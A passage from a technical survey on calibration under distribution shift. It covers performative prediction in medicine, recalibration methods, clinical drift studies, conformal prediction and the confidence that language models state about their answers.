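To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which can't replace this comparison.

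### Retraining and stable points

A common response to a miscalibrated model is to retrain it on new data, but this fails in the heart attack example because no single forecast for the first group is right once doctors act on it. The retrained model gives the group a forecast of 0.15. This is below the treatment threshold of 0.2, so doctors stop treating these patients, and their risk returns to 0.3. The next retraining restores the forecast of 0.3, and the cycle starts again.

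Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define two kinds of solution:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining it just returns the same model.
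- A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as every other model's loss on the data that *that* model would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. An input X is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = 1, a forecast of 0.7 makes the true probability 0.74. Retraining raises the forecast to 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748. With repeated retraining, both settle at 0.75, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 and the forecast is calibrated.

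The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. It forecasts 0.83, but the outcome happens 77% of the time, so the model is overconfident. Its Brier score is still slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because the more extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecasts don't affect the outcome.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A treatment threshold violates the condition on ε because the patient's risk halves when the forecast moves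 from just below 0.2 to just above it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal if these conditions fail, and gives conditions under which searching for the optimal model directly is practical. But optimal predictions are not necessarily good for patients. In the ECMO example, survival forecasts of 5% and 25% are both stable. The first has a Brier score of 0.05 and the second 0.19, so minimizing the Brier score favours the forecast under which more patients die, because near-certain death is easy to predict. To avoid this, the loss has to account for how good the outcome is as well as how accurate the forecast was.

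### Forecasts that stay calibrated while changing the outcome

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that calibrated forecasts can exist despite such reactions.

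Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when the outcome responds abruptly to them, as long as the forecasts don't affect the inputs. The method adjusts its forecasts after each observed outcome, then deploys a random choice among all the predictors it produced. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the resulting forecasts are also approximately stable.

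In the heart attack example, the random choice makes calibration possible despite the threshold. Suppose the model gives a random two thirds of the high-risk patients a forecast just above 0.2 and the rest exactly 0.2. Doctors treat only the first group, so 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 20% of the high-risk patients have a heart attack. The forecasts pass any calibration check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, although the true rate is 15% just above 0.2 and 30% at 0.2. But patients do worse, because a third of those at high risk go untreated. With the original forecast of 0.3, only 15% had a heart attack.

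Perdomo gives an example in which calibrated forecasts are also as inaccurate as possible. The probability of the outcome is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower otherwise. Forecasts that alternate at random between 0.5 and a number just above it are almost perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0 would give a Brier score of 0.01.

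### Forecasts under a stated action

In the heart attack example, 0.3 is the right answer to "What is this patient's risk without treatment?" and the wrong answer to "What will happen to this patient in this hospital?" A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the answer to the first question, together with the risk if the patient does get treatment. In the notation of causal inference, these are

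P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(no treatment)) = 0.3 and P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(treatment)) = 0.15,

where do( ) means that someone sets the treatment from outside. Both numbers stay right when the hospital changes its rule for whom to treat, as long as the treatment works as before. A forecast of what will happen is a mixture of the two, and it changes with the rule.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, study a similar quantity, the expected outcome if the hospital doesn't deploy the model. Under their assumptions, estimating it again from data collected after deployment gives the same forecasts. The forecasts are therefore stable under this kind of retraining, even though they don't minimize the loss on the outcomes that actually occur.

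Forecasts that assume a particular action are harder to check. The forecast of 0.3 without treatment can only be checked against untreated patients, and after deployment everyone in this group is treated. van Amsterdam and colleagues write that building models that make such forecasts requires either large randomized trials or records in which no unobserved factor influences both treatment and outcome. Records often don't meet this condition, for example when doctors treat patients because they look sicker than their records suggest.

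*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. In the ECMO example, such patients would be the only direct evidence that ECMO helps. But doctors may have made an exception for these patients because they seemed healthier than the others, which would make ECMO look more effective than it is.

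### World models under a new policy

The same problem arises when software chooses the actions. A world model predicts what a robot will observe next, given the robot's current state and next action. Developers train and calibrate the model on actions chosen by one policy (a rule for choosing actions), but a planner that uses the model may choose very different actions.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, treat this as a covariate shift, because the action is one of the model's inputs and the robot's arm responds to a given action in the same way whatever the reason for it. They build conformal prediction sets whose radius is roughly the 90th percentile of the model's past errors. For a new policy, they weight each past error by the density ratio, which is the ratio of new to old frequency for the state times the ratio of new to old probability that the policy chooses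 the action in that state.

They tested this on 192 one-step transitions of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding objects. They used the same world model throughout, but drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, for which the model made larger errors. The table shows how often sets meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did contain it, and the effective sample size of the 500 weighted cases.

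| Strength of the shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one the weights imply. Here that distance was below 1%. Under the strongest shift, capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%, because the capped weights correspond to a different policy.

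As is usual for importance weighting, the guarantee requires that P(Y | X) stay the same and that the new policy's states and actions all lie within the old policy's support. It covers a single step and holds on average over all cases. The experiment was also an easy test, because no robot ran a new policy and the weights depended only on the size of the movement, which Mittal and Gupta had used to create the shift. Over many steps, a real planner would also take the robot into new states, possibly ones missing from the old data.

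### Language models judged under a new policy

For language models, a policy is a particular model and prompt, and its actions are the answers it writes. Companies often compare policies by having a cheap language model, the judge, score the answers. They can calibrate the judge by fitting a function f that estimates from its score S the rating Y a more expensive source would give. But a new policy may write longer or more flattering answers that the judge overrates, so the relation between S and Y can change even when the users' questions X don't.

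Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a direct test. They collect a few expensive ratings for the new policy, about 50 to 200, and check whether the mean residual is zero:

E_new[Y − f(S, X)] = 0

The mean residual equals the error in the estimate of the new policy's average quality. If it differs significantly from zero, the recommended response is to recalibrate or not report an absolute score.

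The experiment used 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and five policies based on Llama models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 gave the expensive ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge was calibrated on one policy. The calibration passed the test for a copy of that policy, a policy with a larger model and a policy with a different prompt. It failed for a policy designed to give unhelpful answers. The mean residual there was −0.31, which means the calibrated judge overrated those answers by almost a third of the scale on average. With GPT-5 ratings for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of policies correctly.

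Density ratios, which worked for the robot, failed here. Landesberg and Narayan used them to reweight the first policy's answers and estimate how good the other policies were, but the estimates ranked only 47% of the pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The estimated weights were unreliable even for the copy. For the three policies that really differed, only 19% to 49% of the first policy's answers were typical of the new policy. Generating new answers and having the calibrated judge score them avoids this problem.

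A mean residual of zero is a much weaker condition than calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residual separately in ten bands when this matters. The test can also miss real errors when the sample is small. With 100 ratings and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, it will often miss a bias of 0.04.

The test also assumes that nobody acts on the score before the expensive rating comes in. In the heart attack example, the mean residual after deployment is 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075, which measures how many heart attacks the doctors prevented.

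## Detecting and correcting miscalibration in the new setting

After a model is deployed in a new setting, you can compare its probabilities with what happens there and adjust the probabilities to match. How much miscalibration you can detect and correct depends on whether you have no outcomes (labels) from the new setting, a few, or a continuing stream.

### Recalibration maps

Recalibration passes each forecast p through a map fitted to labelled cases. The simplest maps work on the log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides them by a single number T, chosen to minimize the log loss:

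new log-odds = z / T

With more than two classes, it divides every class's raw score by T before converting the scores to probabilities. Platt scaling has an intercept and a slope:

new log-odds = a + b × z

Temperature scaling is the special case a = 0 and b = 1/T. If you fix b at 1 and fit only a, you multiply all the odds by a constant, as the prevalence correction does. Medical statisticians call Platt scaling of a risk model "logistic recalibration". They report a and b as the calibration intercept and slope, which are 0 and 1 for a calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme.

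Isotonic regression, which Wald and colleagues also used, finds the never-decreasing map g with the lowest total squared error, Σᵢ (g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², without assuming a formula for g. You start with the observed frequency at each forecast and pool neighbouring forecasts wherever the higher one came true less often. If forecasts of 0.5 came true 45% of the time and an equal number of forecasts of 0.7 came true 40% of the time, both are mapped to 0.425.

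Suppose a model gives half of a new hospital's patients 0.2 and the other half 0.9, but only 10% and 60% of them are ill. With plenty of labelled cases, the maps give:

| Map | 0.2 becomes | 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (T ≈ 2) | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Intercept only | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both forecasts were too high, but temperature scaling can only move them towards 0.5 or away from it, so it makes the lower one worse. Changing only the intercept overcorrects the lower forecast. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) reports a similar result from a New York hospital system, where logistic recalibration generally worked better than changing the intercept alone. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of these methods, but it can follow noise when labels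 are scarce. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used Platt scaling instead because its sepsis and delirium datasets were small.

### What an increasing map can't repair

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if its slope b is positive. Both keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUC a little, but it never reverses the order of two patients.

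As the example with digits and colours showed, such maps also can't stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. To see how much they can still help, take the same two hospitals as before, where the technician's mark on an X-ray is informative in the first and random in the second. Suppose that a third of patients smoke, with a cancer risk of 0.4 for smokers and 0.1 for everyone else. A model that learned the first hospital's probabilities correctly gives these forecasts:

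| Patient | Model's forecast | True risk in the second hospital | After isotonic regression there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, no mark | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smoker, no mark | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Non-smoker, mark | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Smoker, mark | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The recalibrated model is calibrated in the second hospital, but it gives the same forecast, 0.26, to smokers without a mark and non-smokers with one. Its Brier score is 0.150, halfway between the scores of a constant forecast (0.160) and a model that uses only smoking (0.140). A recalibration map that could reverse the order of the forecasts would fix this small example, because the original model gives each of the four groups a different forecast. It wouldn't help if the original model gave smokers and non-smokers the same forecast. The general solution is to retrain the model without the mark.

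### With no labels from the new setting

Afrin and Shihab proved that no method can guarantee a good correction without labels or assumptions. Density ratios can help if only the inputs have changed, and the prevalence correction can help if only the prevalence has changed. Otherwise, the main option is to fit a more cautious calibration map before deployment.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested how well such preparation works. They trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners, new wildlife camera locations and new ways of staining tissue samples. For single models, the most effective step was to add a small number of texture photographs, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the map. This helped whichever map the researchers used. Methods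 designed specifically for shifts were not necessarily much better than simple ones.

Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original distribution, probably because lowering confidence helps when accuracy falls but makes the model underconfident when it doesn't. Averaging several models was also among the most effective approaches, and it worked better to calibrate each model before averaging, without the texture images. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

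### How many labels a check needs

Suppose you want to know whether a stated 0.9 is right in the new setting. The observed frequency among n such cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05, you need

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 140

labelled cases with a forecast near 0.9. If only 5% of patients get such a forecast, you need labels for about 2,800 patients chosen at random. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as many, and a forecast of 0.5 takes about 380 cases for the original margin.

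Fitting a Platt map takes fewer labels than checking each forecast value separately, because the map fits only two numbers to all the cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that validating a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 6% of patients have the outcome, collecting 100 cases requires about 1,700 patients.

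Many studies have too few cases to measure calibration precisely. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) tested a model on 160 women, 23 of whom had the disease. The calibration slope was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.09, so the forecasts could have been far too extreme or about right. The article also says that an intercept of −1.83 shows underestimated risk, but a negative intercept normally means that the forecasts are too high. The ECE of 0.341 also suggests that they were too high. If the average forecast had been below the observed rate of 14.7%, as the article states, the ECE could not have exceeded 0.294.

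Labels can also be uncertain. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. A calibration map fitted to the majority opinion treats a 4–3 vote like a unanimous one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the effect on photographs with about 50 human labels each and on pairs of sentences with 100 each. The temperature that best matched the full spread of human answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to single labels, and the ratio was much larger for the sentence pairs. The language models tested were small, with at most 340 million parameters.

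Either temperature can be right, depending on which outcome the forecast is about, so calibration requires choosing the outcome first. If 60% of people choose an answer, the probability that it matches a random person's answer is 0.6, and the probability that it matches the majority's answer is 1.

### Calibration drift in hospitals

A hospital that keeps collecting outcomes can track calibration over time. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) did this for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, then tested each on the next nine years of admissions.

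The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models overestimated risk. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Over the period, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a forecast of 0.20 that was correct at the start should have been about 0.17 by the end. Davis and colleagues found that the overestimation was strongly linked to the falling rate, but that the relationships between the inputs and the outcome had also changed.

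*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission, except that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The more robust models were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, which would make sense if they were closer to being pointwise correct. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when performance changes quickly, instead of only once or twice a year.

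Calibration drift can be much larger. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital, covering 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6% on average. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as care improved, which would raise the predictions while deaths fell.

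A newer study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), followed four systems that hospital staff were using in one large healthcare organization. It tracked them for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis, and System D used scans to predict bad outcomes.

| System | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | AUC before deployment | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later |
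|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

System A's later intercept was −0.36. With its slope of 0.71, the Platt formula implies that forecasts of 0.9 came true about 77% of the time. The AUC had barely changed in the first six months, so monitoring it alone would have missed the early drift.

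Labels took one to three days for System A but two to eight weeks for System C, so Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that don't need labels. Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with falling slopes than changes in patient demographics were. In System A, the standardized coefficients were −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for delays and −0.05 for demographics. These are associations in four anonymous systems at one organization, but missing inputs are easy to monitor.

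Systems A and B prompted staff to act, so successful treatment could explain some of their overestimated risks. Treatment was probably not the main cause of the overestimation in System A, where the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

### Recalibrate at once, or find the cause first?

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model mathematically before asking why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a model from Hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and recalibrates it, but the miscalibration arose because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently.

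If Hospital B's method is unusual, the original model is better for most other hospitals. If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that suits its pathologists. And if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be miscalibrated even at Hospital B.

That planned change is the only reason for Hospital B not to recalibrate for its own use. The other cases show why people should know what a correction was for before they pass on a recalibrated model.

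Investigating the cause of miscalibration can show which parts of a model need to change. In one real example, a model for prostate cancer risk came from a screening trial that asked every participant about family history. In ordinary clinics, doctors may record it only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. A recorded family history then indicates a higher risk than it did in the trial, so the weight on family history has to change as well as the intercept. The same reasoning applies to any clinic that records family history in this way. In another example, models for dementia stayed miscalibrated after researchers refitted the intercept, because the effects of body mass index and cholesterol varied with age.

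Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that success on a few outside datasets doesn't show that a model will work in the next hospital, especially if its inputs reflect how the hospital operates. They want each hospital to validate a model on its own data before using it and to repeat the check regularly. The hospital can first run the model in "silent mode", recording its forecasts without showing them to doctors, and then fine-tune it on the results. Silent mode also keeps the forecasts from changing the outcomes.

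A model's calibration can vary widely between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a COVID-19 mortality model tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for every death it predicted, but the expected range for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUC near 0.90 at an outside hospital, but its calibration slope there was 0.304, where 1 is ideal.

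Swaminathan and colleagues consider it impractical to run such checks at every hospital. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. If a small unit treats 400 patients a year and 10% develop sepsis, it needs two and a half years to collect 100 cases. By then the early data may be out of date. Such units have to rely on knowledge from elsewhere about what causes miscalibration.

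The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and they share an author, Nigam Shah of Stanford. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked for the cause, which can only happen after a check has found the problem. The papers differ most over how quickly to adjust. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, would consider recalibrating whenever it could meaningfully improve decisions, even if the existing model is already better than treating everyone or no one.

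Waiting for a full explanation leaves patients with wrong forecasts. But automatic correction is dangerous when forecasts look too high because treatment worked, since recalibration may then end the treatment, as in the heart attack example. It is therefore worth at least checking for changes in treatment, measurement and definitions before fitting a recalibration map. With few new labels, a small adjustment is also safer than refitting the whole model, which can overfit, according to *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*.

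### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version for numerical outcomes:

1. Fit a model on part of the data.
2. Calculate its absolute errors on n other cases.
3. Take the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
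4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 held-out cases, k is 90. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This works for any model, but a bad model gives wide intervals.

Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore weight the held-out errors by the density ratio w, as Mittal and Gupta later did for the robot arm:

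weight of case i = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where x is the new case. The new case's own weight, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite error, because its true error is unknown. You then take the 90th percentile of the weighted errors. If the new case's weight is above 10%, the interval includes every possible value. With 99 held-out cases of weight 1, this happens once w(x) exceeds 11, so a case from a region with little source data gets an uninformative answer instead of a falsely precise one.

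One experiment tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 repetitions. Unweighted 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift. With the true weights, coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more between repetitions because the weights reduced the effective sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same approach for prevalence shifts, with weights based on the outcome.

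### Adapting to a stream

If the distribution keeps changing in unknown ways, no fixed set of weights will do. But if outcomes arrive one after another, you can adjust the intervals as you go. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α = 0.1 with a working rate αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. They use a step size γ of 0.005, so a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine hits cancel out.

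The average error rate approaches 10% whatever the data do. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval includes everything, so the next case can't be a miss and αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and the opposite happens. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change is γ times the sum of all the (α − errₜ) terms, that sum has to stay small. After T cases, the error rate differs from α by at most

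(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

which is 181/T with these settings. After 10,000 cases the rate is within 2 percentage points of the target, but after 1,000 the guarantee allows a difference of 18 points.

Gibbs and Candès used adaptive conformal inference to predict daily stock market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the version with a fixed error rate failed to maintain its coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. A larger step size, γ, makes the method react faster but also makes the intervals fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that adapts to the size of the shift and has bounds for shorter periods.

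The long-run guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because you could meet it by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. The update also needs outcomes to arrive promptly. If labels took two months, as they do for some of Kopanitsa's diagnoses, the intervals would always lag behind current conditions.

For stated probabilities, a simple alternative is to refit a recalibration map on recent cases at regular intervals. The required sample size limits how fast this can work. If a model makes ten forecasts a week near 0.9, collecting the 140 cases needed for a check takes 14 weeks.

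### From coverage to calibrated probabilities

Correct coverage doesn't make the model's own probabilities right. Suppose a model gives every patient a 0.9 probability of being ill, but only 60% are ill. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common error measure is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true answer, which is 0.1 for ill patients and 0.9 for healthy ones. The 90th percentile of these errors is 0.9, so every patient's prediction set contains both "ill" and "healthy". The sets always contain the truth, which meets the coverage guarantee, but the model still gives a probability of 0.9 when only 60% of patients are ill.

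Coverage is also only an average over all cases, as in the drug dose example. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that their limit on false alarms in detecting AI-written text doesn't hold separately for each subgroup or document length.

*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) adapts conformal methods to produce probabilities. The simplest version sorts patients into bins. Suppose a bin contains 50 source patients, 45 of them ill. You add the new patient to the bin twice, first as healthy and then as ill, which gives shares of 45/51 = 0.88 and 46/51 = 0.90. The share that uses the patient's true outcome is calibrated. If you knew the 51 patients in the bin but not which was the new one, each would be equally likely to be new, so the chance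 that the new patient is ill would equal the share who are ill. Since you don't know the outcome yet, you report the range from 0.88 to 0.90.

Under a covariate shift, each patient is weighted in proportion to their density ratio. If the new patient has a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1, the range becomes 45/60 = 0.75 to 55/60 = 0.92. The range is wider because the source data contains few patients like the new one.

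Density ratios are usually estimates, so Jonkers and Ziegel set a lower and an upper limit for each weight and report the widest resulting range. If every weight could be 20% too high or too low, the range in the example grows to between 0.67 and 0.94. If the limits contain all the true weights with 95% probability, the range contains a calibrated forecast with at least that probability. The same method works for whole distributions and produces a band around the predicted curve.

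In a simulation with five inputs, 90% intervals from three versions of the method contained 83% to 88% of outcomes without weights and 91% to 94% with estimated weights. Allowing for errors in the weights raised this to between 95% and 97% but made the intervals wider.

Jonkers and Ziegel also tested the method on the design of virus shells for gene therapy, where a model's predictions determine which sequences to try next. Weighting brought coverage back to about 90%, sometimes slightly above. Under the strongest shift, two of the three versions had slightly worse CRPS with weights than without, because so few calibration sequences resembled the designed ones. The method suits this task well because how a sequence behaves doesn't depend on why someone chose it, and the designers know roughly how likely they were to choose each one, whereas a hospital rarely knows either of these things about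 its next patients.

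## The stated confidence of language models on new tasks

A language model's confidence in an answer can be treated like a medical forecast. The input X is the question and the model's answer, the outcome Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and the forecast f(X) is the confidence. The environment is the task, the language or the population of users. For example, the environment changes if people who used a model to write code start asking it about medicine.

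For questions with fixed answers, P(Y | X) hardly changes between environments. "Canberra" is the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" whoever asks. Moving a model to a new task is therefore usually a covariate shift, for which the calibration theorem seems to promise that nothing goes wrong. But two of the theorem's conditions fail. The model's confidence is not pointwise correct, since that would mean giving 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. And a set of maths problems has practically no inputs in common with a set of medical questions. (P(Y | X) can also change, for example if the facts change or a new grader is stricter.)

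On a new task, the mix of answers behind each confidence level changes. Suppose a model answers questions on a school exam with a confidence of 0.9. Nine tenths of these answers concern material that was well covered in its training, and 95% of those are right. The rest concern questions that only look familiar, and 45% of those are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the model is calibrated at 0.9. On a specialist exam, the proportions are reversed, and only 50% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

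### Three sources of confidence

There are three common ways to get a confidence from a language model:

- Token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean over all the tokens.
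- Written confidence. The prompt asks the model to write down the probability that its answer is right.
- Agreement among samples. The model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and the confidence in one answer is the share of the others that match it.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. If a model asked for Australia's capital is equally likely to answer "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", the first token has a probability of only 0.5, even if the model never names another city. The confidence a model states in its answer can depend on how the prompt asks for it. Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

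*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares these sources on nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It covers 36 combinations of model and dataset, using two maths datasets and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the averages.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
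| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Written confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |

Agreement has by far the best Brier score and AUC, but generating 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. BASC, the method Zollo and colleagues propose, needs only one answer per question at deployment and no labels. In preparation, the model answers each of a few hundred questions twice, and BASC records whether the two answers match. The probability of a match is the question's agreement rate. A single pair of answers gives a poor estimate of that rate, but averaging over many questions with similar token probabilities gives their average agreement rate. Isotonic regression then maps the token probability to that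 average. The learned version of BASC replaces the token probability with a score computed from the model's internal state.

Zollo and colleagues prove that as the number of questions grows, BASC's confidence becomes calibrated for agreement. Its calibration error for correctness is at most its calibration error for agreement plus the average difference between agreement and correctness among answers with the same confidence. Unlabelled questions can't reduce that difference, so if a model repeats the same wrong answer 90% of the time, BASC will learn to give that answer high confidence.

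The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. To test BASC when this assumption fails, Zollo and colleagues fitted it on maths problems in some languages and tested it on problems in others. They then did the same across maths datasets and across sets of factual questions. The table shows the ECE.

| Source of confidence | New languages | New maths dataset | New set of factual questions |
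|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Written confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

Without a shift, both versions of BASC had an ECE of about 0.045 on maths. Moving to the other maths dataset doubled the ECE of the learned version and tripled that of the version based on token probabilities, which became worse than no correction. The same token probability evidently corresponds to different agreement rates in the two datasets. Agreement among 100 samples involves no fitted map that has to transfer between datasets, but its ECE was still four times as large on factual questions as on maths, probably because models repeat wrong facts more consistently than wrong calculations.

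### Calibration by kind of question

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the written confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
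- Calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Looking up a particular word in a well-known book.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

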